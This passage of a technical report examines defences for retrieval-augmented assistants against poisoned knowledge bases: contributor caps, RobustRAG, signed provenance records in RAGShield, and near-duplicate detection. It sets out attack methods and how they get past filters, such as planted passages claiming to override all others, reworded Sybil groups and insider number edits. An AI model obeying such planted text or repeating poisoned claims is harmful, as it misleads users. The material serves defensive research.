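The cap has not visibly reduced total submissions to arXiv. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October, the first month of the cap, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They grew 4.4% that month, compared with an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. October is often busier than September, so one month can't show what would have happened without the cap. The total is also a poor measure of the policy, because the heaviest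 users could be submitting less while people who send one or two papers each account for most of the growth. A cap on each person does little to limit growth in the number of people or accounts.

arXiv has also made trust easier to lose. Authors whose papers contain unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. After that they typically need three peer-reviewed submissions before the restrictions end, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. The scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence", which protects honest authors but also spares anyone who removes the obvious traces. The penalty deters people because a suspended author can't easily become somebody else. On a forum where a new account takes a minute to open, the same suspension would achieve little.

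### What the gates cost

The best evidence on the drawbacks of requiring accounts comes from Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021). They studied 136 wikis that had let anyone edit and then suddenly began requiring people to log in. This was close to an experiment because they could compare each wiki's activity before and after the change.

The account requirement deterred a large share of low-quality edits, but most of the edits it deterred were good ones. Few of the people it turned away opened an account. People who already had accounts also contributed less, perhaps because fewer visitors were making small changes for them to respond to.

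The result follows from how common good edits are. Suppose a wiki receives 900 good edits and 100 bad ones a week, and the new rule stops half of the bad ones and a fifth of the good ones. It is then far more effective against bad edits, yet it has stopped 50 of them and 180 good ones, so 78% of what the wiki lost was worth having. (These numbers are invented, and Hill and Shaw's differ from wiki to wiki.)

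Hill and Shaw studied volunteers, who can leave if they have to open an account. A company's employees are already logged in and have a reason to correct the pages they use, so requiring accounts is likely to lose far fewer good edits there. They also measured ordinary vandalism. Someone who plans to change an assistant's answers will open an account, so the requirement probably stops a smaller share of deliberate poisoning than of vandalism.

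Reviewing newcomers' edits seems to reduce participation less than requiring accounts does. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Chau Tran, Kaylea Champion and colleagues, 2022) examined 17 language editions of Wikipedia, some of which had introduced a system that holds back edits by less trusted editors until someone approves them. The system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of sight. There was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. The comparison with Hill and Shaw is loose because the two studies cover different sites and measures, but it suggests that a public collection with enough reviewers should accept submissions from strangers but publish them only after review, and require accounts only where reviewers can't keep up.

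### The Zhemao hoaxes

Gates based on past work are reliable only if a good record predicts good behaviour. From 2012 to 2022, an editor called Zhemao invented large parts of medieval Russian history in more than 200 articles on Chinese Wikipedia. The articles described wars, rulers and a great silver mine at Kashin in fine detail, with footnotes and links to one another. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used several other accounts to support the main one. In 2022 Yifan, a Chinese novelist interested in the mine, checked the references and found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Zhemao apologised and admitted to being a housewife who had no degree, could not read Russian, and had invented material to fill the gaps left by machine translation.

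None of the commonly used checks would have stopped this, because the account was old, had thousands of edits, and belonged to a real person whom other editors had come to respect. Each accepted article added to the account's reputation, although most of the editors who accepted them could not read the sources. An assistant that retrieved articles from Chinese Wikipedia during those years could have repeated the stories with a citation.

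A numerical reputation score would have made matters worse. A well-known formula, from the beta reputation system that Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, is

reputation = (a + 1) / (a + r + 2)

where a is the number of accepted contributions and r the number of rejected ones. A new account starts at 0.5. An honest newcomer with three accepted documents scores 4/5, or 0.8. An account with 200 accepted articles scores 201/202, or 0.995, and if reviewers then prove that one of them is a fabrication, it drops to 201/203, or 0.990. A proven fabricator still ranks far above the newcomer. Proven fabrication should therefore cost an account its whole standing, as it nearly does at arXiv, and reopen everything the account has added.

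It would also help to count only documents that someone has compared with their sources, and to score contributors separately for each subject. Checking every document that thoroughly is too much work, but an operator can check a random sample that includes documents from the most trusted contributors. If reviewers check 2% of documents in full, the chance that they examine at least one of 200 false articles is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. If an attacker needs only five documents, the chance is under 10%. Random checks would probably have ended the Zhemao hoaxes within a few years, but they offer little protection against someone who builds up an honest record and exploits it in a single attack.

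Zhemao seems to have wanted an audience more than influence over anyone's decisions, but software developers have dealt with a contributor who built trust in order to do harm. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did about two years of useful work on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired maintainer to share control. After gaining a maintainer's rights, Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers running the tool in early 2024.

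### Limiting influence at retrieval

Because some attackers will pass every vetting check, an operator can also limit how many of the top-k passages come from any one contributor. The search program ranks passages as usual and goes down the list, skipping any passage whose contributor already has c places. It should count passages, not documents, because one long document can fill several places.

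Suppose the system gives the answer that most of the k passages support. The attacker then needs a majority, m = ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 passages, and the number of identities this takes is m/c, rounded up. With k = 10 the majority is 6:

| Cap per contributor | Identities needed for 6 of 10 passages |
|---|---|
| No cap | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |

With a cap of 2, an attacker needs three accounts, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. If an account requires only a free e-mail address, getting three takes almost no effort, and the cap is of little use except against a careless attacker. If each account needs 500 edits at a minute apiece, the cap raises the work of an attack from about 8 hours to 25. Without a cap, one account is enough, so account requirements and caps are each largely wasted without the other.

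The table overstates the protection because honest passages do not always contain an answer. In the laptop example, only two of the shop's passages stated the 30-day limit. Three planted passages would outnumber them, and an attacker would need two identities to plant three passages under a cap of 2 per identity.

A cap can even help an attacker if the operator applies it to everyone. Suppose one employee wrote all of the shop's pages. With k = 5 and a cap of 2, only two of those pages can reach the model, and the other three places go to other people who have written about laptop returns, possibly including the attacker. The cap should apply to open collections, where nobody has approved the contributors, but not to policies that someone has reviewed.

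Counting passages also helps only if the system gives them equal weight. The model usually reads them all together, and one can dominate. Eve displaced the genuine sales report with a false one just by writing in it that it overrode all others. Lu and colleagues needed only a single document for most of their targeted questions, and even a cap of 1 would allow that.

Chong Xiang, Tong Wu and colleagues (2024) designed RobustRAG to remove that advantage. The model sees one passage at a time and either answers the question from it or replies that the passage does not help. In one version, software then extracts keywords from these answers, counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the keywords that remain. Another version combines the answers word by word, using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

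Suppose seven of ten passages lead to the answer "30 days", two planted ones lead to "10 days", and one leads to no useful answer. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers, it drops "10 days". A planted instruction to ignore every other document doesn't affect the answers from those documents, because the model reads each passage separately.

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer stays correct whatever the planted passages contain, as long as there are no more than a fixed number of them. Combined with a cap on passages per contributor, this proof also shows how many malicious contributors the answer can withstand. If the answer is safe against any two planted passages, a cap of two makes it safe against any one contributor, and a cap of one makes it safe against any two.

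Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that RobustRAG rests on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Each useful passage must answer the question on its own, and the search must find plenty of such passages. If one page states that laptops count as electronics and another that customers may return electronics within 30 days, neither alone tells a customer whether a laptop can be returned, and RobustRAG may discard both. The method is also slow and expensive, because with k = 10 the keyword version runs the model eleven times for each question instead of once. These objections are strong for a general assistant but weaker for short factual questions put to an open collection, where many contributors repeat the same facts and Sybil attacks are easiest.

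Both the cap and the proof require the operator to know who wrote each passage, and a page's address often doesn't identify the author. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an attack on AI research assistants that adds a short text to a page the assistants already use, such as a Reddit thread. A cap that counts websites would treat the attacker and everyone else in the thread as one contributor. A connector's account also hides individual authors, so an operator who wants to limit each person's influence has to store the author's name with the text when it enters the collection.

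## Signing documents and recording their origin

A contributor's name stored beside a passage is useful only if that person supplied the text and nobody has changed it since. Digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is theirs, can establish most of this. Xu and colleagues recommend basing defences partly on provenance, the record of a document's origin and changes, because planted documents are now often too well written for a filter to find anything odd in them.

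### How a signature works

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The common SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into a 32-byte number. The same text always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different one.

Signing also requires a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Suppose a supplier sends a shop a page that says customers may return laptops within 30 days:

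1. The supplier computes the page's hash, adds its own name and the time, and uses the private key to produce a signature for all three.
2. The shop's ingestion program computes the hash of the page it received and compares it with the hash in the supplier's record.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature fits the record.
4. It checks that the key belongs to the supplier and that the supplier hasn't cancelled it.

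If an attacker changes 30 days to 10, the page no longer matches its hash. If the attacker replaces the hash too, the signature is no longer valid. If the attacker then signs the new record with another key, the shop finds that the key isn't the supplier's. The program has to make every check. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) point out in *RAGtrap* that a record moved to a different text still has a valid signature. Only recomputing the text's hash reveals the swap.

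None of these checks can show that 30 days is the right limit. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) demonstrates this on an assistant that runs offline on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and receives its documents in signed packs. The experimenters added 150 poisoned passages to a pack of 950 and signed it with the publisher's current key. Two different checking programs accepted it. The assistant had answered 30 test questions correctly with the clean pack. With the poisoned one, it answered none of them correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 47%. Someone therefore has to check a document's claims before signing it.

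### RAGShield's signed records and trust tiers

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies signatures to US government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. The first version, from April 2026, covers the whole path from a document's arrival to the answer, while a later version concentrates on altered numbers. Each document has a record with six parts:

- h, the hash of the text after a program has removed invisible characters and hidden text
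- s, the source
- τ, the source's trust tier
- k, a fingerprint of the signing key
- t, the time of signing
- σ, the signature, which covers h, s and t

The signature does not cover the trust tier. An operator should therefore look the tier up in its own list of sources, since anyone able to edit the records could otherwise promote a document without invalidating its signature. Patil uses five tiers:

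| Tier | Examples | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Federal law and regulations | 1.0 |
| Official | Publications of the tax agency (IRS) | 0.8 |
| Institutional | Government audit reports, memos between agencies | 0.6 |
| Public | Comments sent in by the public | 0.3 |
| Unknown | Unsigned and old files | 0.1 |

The search program multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust:

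score = sim × τ^α

The operator chooses α. At 0, trust has no effect, and higher values favour trusted sources more strongly. Suppose someone asks whether the tax deduction for a home office requires records. A false public comment says it does not and matches the question closely, while the IRS page is correct but worded differently:

| Document | Similarity | τ | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
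|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.520 | 0.285 |
| IRS page | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.716 | 0.640 |

The IRS page outranks the comment once α exceeds about 0.18. But at α = 1, an IRS page on a different tax, with a similarity of only 0.40, scores 0.320 and also outranks the comment. That is harmless here because the comment is false. If the comment were the only document to mention that an online form was broken, people asking about the form would get a page on something else.

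RAGShield also sets a minimum tier for sensitive subjects: 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for questions about procedures.

### Trust labels that follow the text

A document's trust label has to stay with its text as the system processes it. In RAGShield, each passage inherits its document's label, and each embedding inherits its passage's label. As under Biba's low-water mark, the set of passages retrieved for a question gets the least trusted label among them. The answer gets the less trusted of that label and the question's label. Patil proves that under these rules no text gains trust at any step.

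The proof covers only the steps that have a rule, and some systems include steps that don't. LightRAG, for example, uses a language model to write short descriptions of the things that documents mention and the links between them, then retrieves these descriptions along with passages. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that excluded any document whose hash was missing from an approved list. The filter kept out every planted passage, but some attacks still succeeded through the descriptions.

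The same thing happened with a genuine amendment to the regulations that was missing from the list. Its wording reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases and never as a passage. A system like this has to check documents before writing descriptions from them. Even then, a list of hashes can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, and the amendment may be what users most need.

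### What RAGShield's test measured

Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. A further test had an insider replace 20 of the existing passages. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Attack | Attack documents | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, no signature | 15 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
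| Outsider, forged signature | 10 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider, valid signature | 10 | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 20 | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who replaces existing passages | 20 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

Without any defence, the attacks succeeded on only 8% to 13% of questions, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG, which planted five texts for each question from the same set. Here each attack had at most 20 documents for 200 questions, so most questions can't have had a document of their own. The defence was therefore tested against weak attacks. With 200 questions, a result of 0% is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

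Signatures stopped outside attackers but had no effect on insiders. The content checks alone did as well as the full system, so signatures added no measurable protection beyond them. The test also doesn't support the trust-weighted ranking, because attack success stayed at 0% for every α from 0 to 3, including 0, where the ranking ignores trust. A simplified copy of RobustRAG, which uses no signatures, kept attack success at 0.5% or below.

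One of the content checks flags a new document that covers the same subject as a trusted one but is not nearly identical to it. An honest amendment also fits that description. Patil reports a false-positive rate of 0% but describes no trial with honest new documents. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, identifies a similar problem in testing trust labels. If the experimenter marks only the poison as untrusted, the label identifies the poison perfectly, which it would not do in a real collection. The study therefore added tests on text of mixed origin.

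Patil also simulated the signatures with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to make and check a code, so anyone who can check a document can also forge one. The result for forged signatures shows that the program rejects a wrong code, but the security of a real system would depend on public-key signatures. These are fast enough to be practical. Kapelinski and Kreutz measured about 56 microseconds to sign a passage with Ed25519, a common public-key method, and 29 with HMAC.

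The insider who replaced existing passages changed one number in each, such as 1788 to 1789. The old and new versions had an average similarity of 0.996, and the content checks examined only new documents. The system would have detected every edit if it had rehashed the documents after they arrived. Patil recommends doing this and estimates that the hash and signature checks together take about 1.1 milliseconds per document, or about two minutes for a nightly check of 100,000 documents. An insider with a signing key could sign the altered version, so a change to a signed document should also require a second person's approval.

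### Does a large signed share protect a collection?

Patil claims a mathematical limit on attackers who can't produce valid signatures. If p is the share of documents with valid signatures, then

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without the defence

By this formula, signing 90% of a collection would cut an attack's success rate from 97% to at most 9.7%. An operator might conclude that signing most of the collection is enough.

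That depends on how the system treats new unsigned documents. If it rejects them all, an outsider can't add anything, whatever p is. If it still accepts them, the actual success rate can be more than 5,000 times the limit. Kapelinski and Kreutz reran part of the PoisonedRAG experiment with a small open model and 500 planted passages for 100 questions, and 98% of the answers matched the attacker's. If the operator of that collection had signed all 2,681,468 clean texts and accepted the 500 planted ones unsigned, p would have been 99.98% and the formula would have allowed a success rate of at most 0.018%. But an ordinary search ignores signatures, so the same passages would have reached the model and the rate would still have been 98%.

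The proof wrongly assumes that an attacker's success shrinks in proportion to the share of unsigned documents. That would be roughly true only if the system picked its top k documents at random instead of by similarity.

Trust-weighted ranking can also keep unsigned passages out, but this too depends on α and not on p. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.99 and the lowest trust tier, 0.1, outranks IRS pages with a similarity of 0.70 if α is below about 0.17. At α = 1 the planted passage scores 0.099, and any IRS page with a similarity above 0.124 outranks it. Honest unsigned documents would almost never appear at that setting either, so the effect is much the same as rejecting all unsigned documents.

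### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything in its owner's name, and trust-weighted ranking then helps the thief's documents rank higher. With α = 1, the IRS page above scores 0.640. A false document signed with a top-tier key needs a similarity above 0.64 to outrank that page, compared with above 0.80 without trust weighting.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) has the same weakness in another form. It scores each document by weighting provenance at 45%, agreement with the other retrieved documents at 35% and relevance at 20%, and drops any that score below 0.35. Relevance counts least because the attacker has worked to maximise it. A document with the maximum provenance score gets at least 0.45 overall, so the filter can never drop it. This protects correct pages that disagree with the rest, but also planted pages with a forged or stolen label.

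The owner of a stolen key has to cancel it, and every system that relies on the key has to receive notice of the cancellation. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, one of the two checking programs accepted a pack signed with a cancelled key. The time in a signed record doesn't reliably show which documents are safe, because the signer enters it and a thief can backdate it. The operator therefore needs its own record of when each document arrived.

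The operator then has to remove whatever the thief added. Kapelinski and Kreutz sign a record for every passage and index the records by source, so that an operator can delete everything from one source. They tested this on 206 documents containing 618 planted passages and 672 clean ones. Deleting by source removed no clean passages, while deleting whole documents would have removed all 672. The researchers assigned the sources using labels that showed which passages were poisoned, so the test assumes somebody has already identified the malicious source.

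A dishonest insider needs no stolen key. For this case, Patil gives the strength of the defence as

D + (1 − D) × F

where D is the share of attacks that the content checks catch and F is the share of the rest that investigators later trace from the records. With D at 60% and F at 90%, this comes to 96%. But 40% of the attacks would still have reached users, and tracing them afterwards doesn't undo the answers they changed. An operator should report the two figures separately.

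### Old files and a collection that is already poisoned

Most existing documents have no signature. Patil acknowledges that most government documents lack the necessary signing system, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register, the government's official journal. RAGShield's plan is to allow unsigned files limited trust according to what the operator can establish:

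| Evidence | Highest trust allowed |
|---|---|
| The file came from the right web address over a secure connection | 0.5 |
| The operator recorded its hash on arrival | 0.6 |
| Several official sources agree with it | 0.8 |
| It has a full signed record | 1.0 |

The first version describes the three lower levels but does not implement them. A hash recorded on arrival can show that a file has not changed since then, but not who wrote it or what happened to it earlier. If an operator signs its whole archive at once, any poisoned files already in it get valid signatures. It is safer to sign old files gradually, after someone has compared them with their sources, starting with those the assistant retrieves most often.

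RAGShield's content checks compare new documents with existing ones, so they are also weaker when the collection is already poisoned. Patil planted poison among the existing documents before switching the system on. Later attacks succeeded on none of the questions when 1% or 2% of those documents were poisoned, on 5.7% of questions at 5%, and on 12.9% at 10%, with no further rise up to 20%. The test was small, and even the 0% results are compatible with a true rate of 5.2%. These percentages, like the signed share, may also reassure an operator too much, because an attacker who wants to get one false claim past the checks has to poison only the few documents on that subject.

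### Other provenance designs

*Proof-Carrying Answers* extends the checks to the finished answer. It attaches a signature and a proof to every retrieved passage, according to Liu, Che and Li (2026) in *TrustRAG*. It includes a claim only if every passage supporting it passes the checks, and otherwise gives no answer.

A Merkle tree can be used to prove that a passage belongs to a signed collection. A program hashes every passage, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which the operator signs. To prove that a passage belongs, the program needs only one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, about 20 for a million passages. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses the same structure for pieces of audio. Any new document changes the top hash, so the operator has to sign again after every update.

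Signing reveals later tampering but not poison already in the document, as the speaker concedes in Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, the transcript of a talk on the method. The speaker hoped the method would stop 58% to 60% of attacks but described no experiment behind the figure. Verifying a source also does not guarantee that the answer relies on it, because a citation does not confirm that the source shaped the answer, as Faizan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *ProvenAI*.

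In *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), subject experts also judge the content of each proposed document. They compare it with its sources and vote, and the document enters the collection if 70% approve. The system then stores the document's hash on a blockchain, a record copied across many parties so that none can alter it alone.

In a group of ten, an attacker needs seven votes to add a false document but only four to block a correction. If all ten members spend four minutes on each document, each review takes 40 minutes of expert time, ten times as much as the single approval in the help-desk example. D-RAG also hides who proposed a document to keep the vote fair, which makes it impossible to cap one contributor's share of the passages or find everything else a dishonest member proposed. The D-RAG experiments measured document ranking and speed, and none included a poisoned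 document.

Liu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with secret scores from a committee of experts. A document's trust is its average score divided by the maximum possible score, and the search multiplies this trust by a weight and adds it to the document's similarity. If five experts score out of ten and all give a false document 2, its trust is 0.20. If one corrupt expert gives it 10 instead, its trust rises to 0.36. Liu and colleagues state that a score reflects the committee's approval, not the document's truth, and they offer no protection if enough members collude.

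*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) scores whole sources and updates each score with feedback from the services that use the source. A source could therefore build up a good score and exploit it later, much as Jia Tan earned trust in the XZ Utils project and then abused it.

A blockchain is most useful when several organisations, such as hospitals, share a collection but don't trust any one of them to keep the records. A company with its own collection can get much the same protection from signed records and an append-only log.

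## Recognising new documents that make the same claim

Signed records and logs show who added each document and when, but not whether five documents from five accounts all make the same false claim. To find that out, a program has to compare the documents with one another by their wording, their embeddings or the claims they contain.

### Shared words

The usual measure of shared wording is Jaccard similarity. For two sets of words A and B, it is the number of words in both divided by the number in either:

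J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Suppose the shop's collection contains these sentences:

- Customers may return laptops within 30 days.
- Customers may return laptops within 10 days.
- Laptop buyers have ten days to send a machine back.

The first two share six of their eight distinct words, so they score 0.75 even though they contradict each other. The last two agree, but they share only one of their 16 distinct words, "days", so they score 0.06. Jaccard similarity therefore detects copied wording but not whether two documents make the same claim.

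Many programs compare short runs of words, called shingles, so that word order counts too. With runs of three words, the first two sentences share three of seven shingles and score 0.43. One changed word matters much less in a longer text. In a 400-word page, it alters at most three of the 398 shingles, so the old and new versions still score 0.985. A copy of a genuine page is therefore a near-duplicate of the original whether the change falsifies a figure or honestly corrects one.

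Comparing every pair of N documents takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. *Mining of Massive Datasets* (Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman) gives a figure of about 500 billion for a million documents, which takes more than five days at a million comparisons a second. An operator who receives 10,000 uploads a month can compare them with each other in about 50 seconds at that rate, because there are only about 50 million pairs. Comparing the same uploads with a million older documents would take nearly three hours, and at that size a shortcut becomes worthwhile.

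### MinHash and SimHash

MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle in the document a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest. Repeating this with, say, 100 different functions gives a list of 100 minimums.

For any one function, the probability that two documents have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity, J. Every shingle in the two documents combined is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the minimums match only if the shingle that gets it occurs in both. The share of matching minimums is therefore an estimate of J. Its standard error is √(J(1 − J)/n) for a list of n numbers, or 0.04 when J is 0.8 and n is 100.

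A further step, called banding, avoids comparing every pair of lists. The program cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents only if at least one of their bands is identical. For a pair with similarity s:

1. All r numbers in a given band match with probability s^r.
2. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r.
3. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. The pair becomes a candidate for comparison with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

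With 20 bands of 5 numbers, a pair at 0.8 becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996, while a pair at 0.32 does so with probability 0.065. Other settings move the cut-off. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) used 16 bands of 4 and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used 14 bands of 8, both to remove duplicates from text for training language models:

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 16 bands of 4 | 14 bands of 8 |
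|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 | 0.924 |
| 0.60 | 0.802 | 0.891 | 0.211 |
| 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.644 | 0.053 |
| 0.32 | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.002 |

The program flags a candidate pair only if its similarity reaches a threshold, which was 0.8 in both of those projects. Six documents form 15 pairs. If the pairs are independent and each has a similarity of 0.32, there is about a 63% chance that 20 bands of 5 will produce at least one candidate, but the threshold check will then reject it. More sensitive banding therefore can't help a word filter catch reworded documents. The operator would have to lower the threshold, which would probably also flag many honest documents that use the same vocabulary.

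SimHash, which Moses Charikar described in 2002, condenses a document into one fingerprint, often 64 bits long. To make a 64-bit fingerprint, the program hashes each word to 64 bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the value most common at that position among the word hashes. Documents with similar wording get fingerprints that differ in few positions. In 2007 Google engineers found that a difference of at most three bits worked well for detecting near-duplicates among eight billion web pages. Three bits out of 64 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the documents' word counts, so SimHash at that setting also finds only close copies.

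### A test with reworded groups

Language models have made it easy to write the same claim in several different ways. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. For each of 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a small open model wrote six passages of about 100 words that support the same false answer. The average word overlap between passages in a group was 0.32, and the highest was 0.60.

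They tested filters on a subset of 500 questions, where the average overlap was 0.27, and compared the reworded groups with groups of six near-identical copies:

| Filter | Copied groups flagged | Reworded groups flagged | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
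| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The word filter failed completely partly because an earlier step in making the benchmark had limited the overlap to 0.60. But an attacker can apply the same limit. A model that runs on an ordinary gaming computer wrote the passages, so an operator should assume that anyone who wants to get past a word filter can.

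The embedding filter does much better because rewording changes the words more than the subject. But its false-positive rates look lower than they would be in use, because Lee and Kim count detections per group but false positives per pair, and a group of six passages contains 15 pairs. If one close pair is enough to flag a group and the pairs are independent, six legitimate passages on one subject would cause a false alarm 24% of the time at 0.95 and 86% of the time at 0.90. Pairs within a group are not independent, so the true rates are probably lower, but they could still be many times the rates in the table.

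Lee and Kim also tested a filter based on how predictable the wording is. It flagged 99% of the reworded groups, but they don't report its false-positive rate. Other researchers have found that planted and genuine texts overlap considerably on this measure.

### How rewording changes the answers

Rewording also made the attack more effective. Lee and Kim gave one model, Qwen2.5-72B, ten passages per question: six planted, two supporting the correct answer and two fillers.

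| Model's response | With six copies | With six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The attacker's answer appeared almost six times as often with reworded passages as with copies, possibly because reworded passages look like independent evidence. An attacker therefore has a reason to reword even if the operator has no filter. But copies reduced accuracy at least as much. On the full benchmark, the same model answered up to 47% of questions correctly with no planted passages. A filter for exact and near-exact copies is still worth running, and it takes little compute.

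These rates are far below PoisonedRAG's, partly because Lee and Kim placed two helpful passages beside the planted ones and required the answer to match the expected wording exactly. When they let the search choose the passages, five models gave the attacker's answer to 15–22% of questions. The comparison between copied and reworded passages used one model and a fixed mix of passages, so the sixfold increase may not carry over to other systems.

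The experiment shows that checking for shared words isn't enough and that embeddings can catch most of what it misses. An embedding filter may not catch 86% of real attacks, though, because Lee and Kim limited the word overlap but did not try to make the embeddings differ, as an attacker who knew about the filter would.

### Setting an embedding threshold

The figure of 0.95 also can't simply be copied to another system. Lee and Kim used an embedding model called E5, whose similarities mostly fall between 0.7 and 1 even for loosely related texts. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, used a different model, BGE. They took passages that a search had retrieved for the same question from a clean collection and found an average distance of 0.877 between them. For embeddings of length 1,

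distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

so this distance corresponds to a similarity of about 0.62. With that model, a threshold of 0.95 would be much stricter.

An operator should therefore set the threshold from its own documents. It can measure the similarity between pairs of legitimate documents on the same subject and work out how many false alarms each threshold would cause. Suppose 40 new legitimate documents on one subject arrive in a week, making 780 pairs. At Lee and Kim's rates, the filter would flag about 94 of these pairs at a threshold of 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and two at 0.99. Monthly reports written from a template would cause many more false alarms, so it makes sense to set separate thresholds for different types of document.

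Finding the stored passages nearest to a new one requires only modest extra computing, because the system already has the embeddings and search software. It should compare passages rather than whole documents, because a planted paragraph may hardly affect the embedding of a long report.

### What an embedding hides

Two documents can have very similar embeddings and still contradict each other. For the later version of RAGShield, Patil changed a US tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, and the old and new versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Across 174 such changes in 12 passages, the average similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Large changes moved the embedding no further than small ones.

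The explanation is that many embedding models average over all the tokens in a passage. If an amount takes up t of n tokens, then

change in the embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

where B is the largest change that replacing one token can cause. With three tokens out of 300, the change is at most 1% of B, whether the amount rises by $1 or $50,000. Patil presents this as a proof, but it treats the other 297 tokens as unaffected. In modern models the representation of each token depends on its neighbours, so the limit isn't strict. The measurements support the conclusion anyway.

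This affects burst detection differently from the defences that Patil criticises, most of which look for passages that stand out. A check for near-duplicates would flag a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.9998, but it would flag a harmless second upload of the same page just as readily, and it wouldn't show the reviewer which document had the right amount. A group of similar documents about a deduction may contain both true and false ones.

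### Extracting and comparing amounts

RAGShield therefore extracts the amounts themselves and turns each one into a claim made up of a subject, a qualifier, a value and a unit. "The standard deduction for single filers is $15,000" becomes (standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars). Fixed text patterns find the amounts, and another 120 patterns identify their subjects. If a sentence gives an amount without naming its subject, as lines in tax worksheets often do, RAGShield takes the subject from a nearby sentence. This step alone raised the share of amounts with a subject from 87% to 98.5%.

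The program stores the claims in a register and compares each new claim with those from other sources:

| What the other sources show | Result |
|---|---|
| At least two sources, and more than 80% agree | Verified |
| At least two sources, and none agree | Suspicious |
| At least two sources, with agreement in between | Disputed |
| One source, which disagrees | Suspicious |
| One source that agrees, or none | Unverified |

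If a new document gives the deduction as $15,500 but all three sources give $15,000, the program blocks the document. It also keeps a calendar of expected changes. The IRS usually announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in June is suspicious in itself.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications, from which the program extracted 2,205 amounts and percentages. Patil made 430 attacks by changing dollar amounts, usually by $1 to $1,000 and sometimes by about 3%. RAGShield detected all 430, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82%.

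The perfect score covers only attacks on claims that appeared in at least two passages and that the program had already read successfully. Only 86 of the 199 distinct claims appeared in at least two passages. The other 113 each appeared in one, so if an insider altered the amount there, the register would have nothing to compare it with.

The false-positive test is even weaker. Patil ran the program on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no such amounts, so it had nothing to check and could hardly have raised a false alarm. The cases that matter are legitimate changes to an amount. When the IRS raises a deduction, the first document with the new amount disagrees with every older source, just as a poisoned one would. The calendar and a check of the tax year should prevent this false alarm, but Patil tested them on only eight cases.

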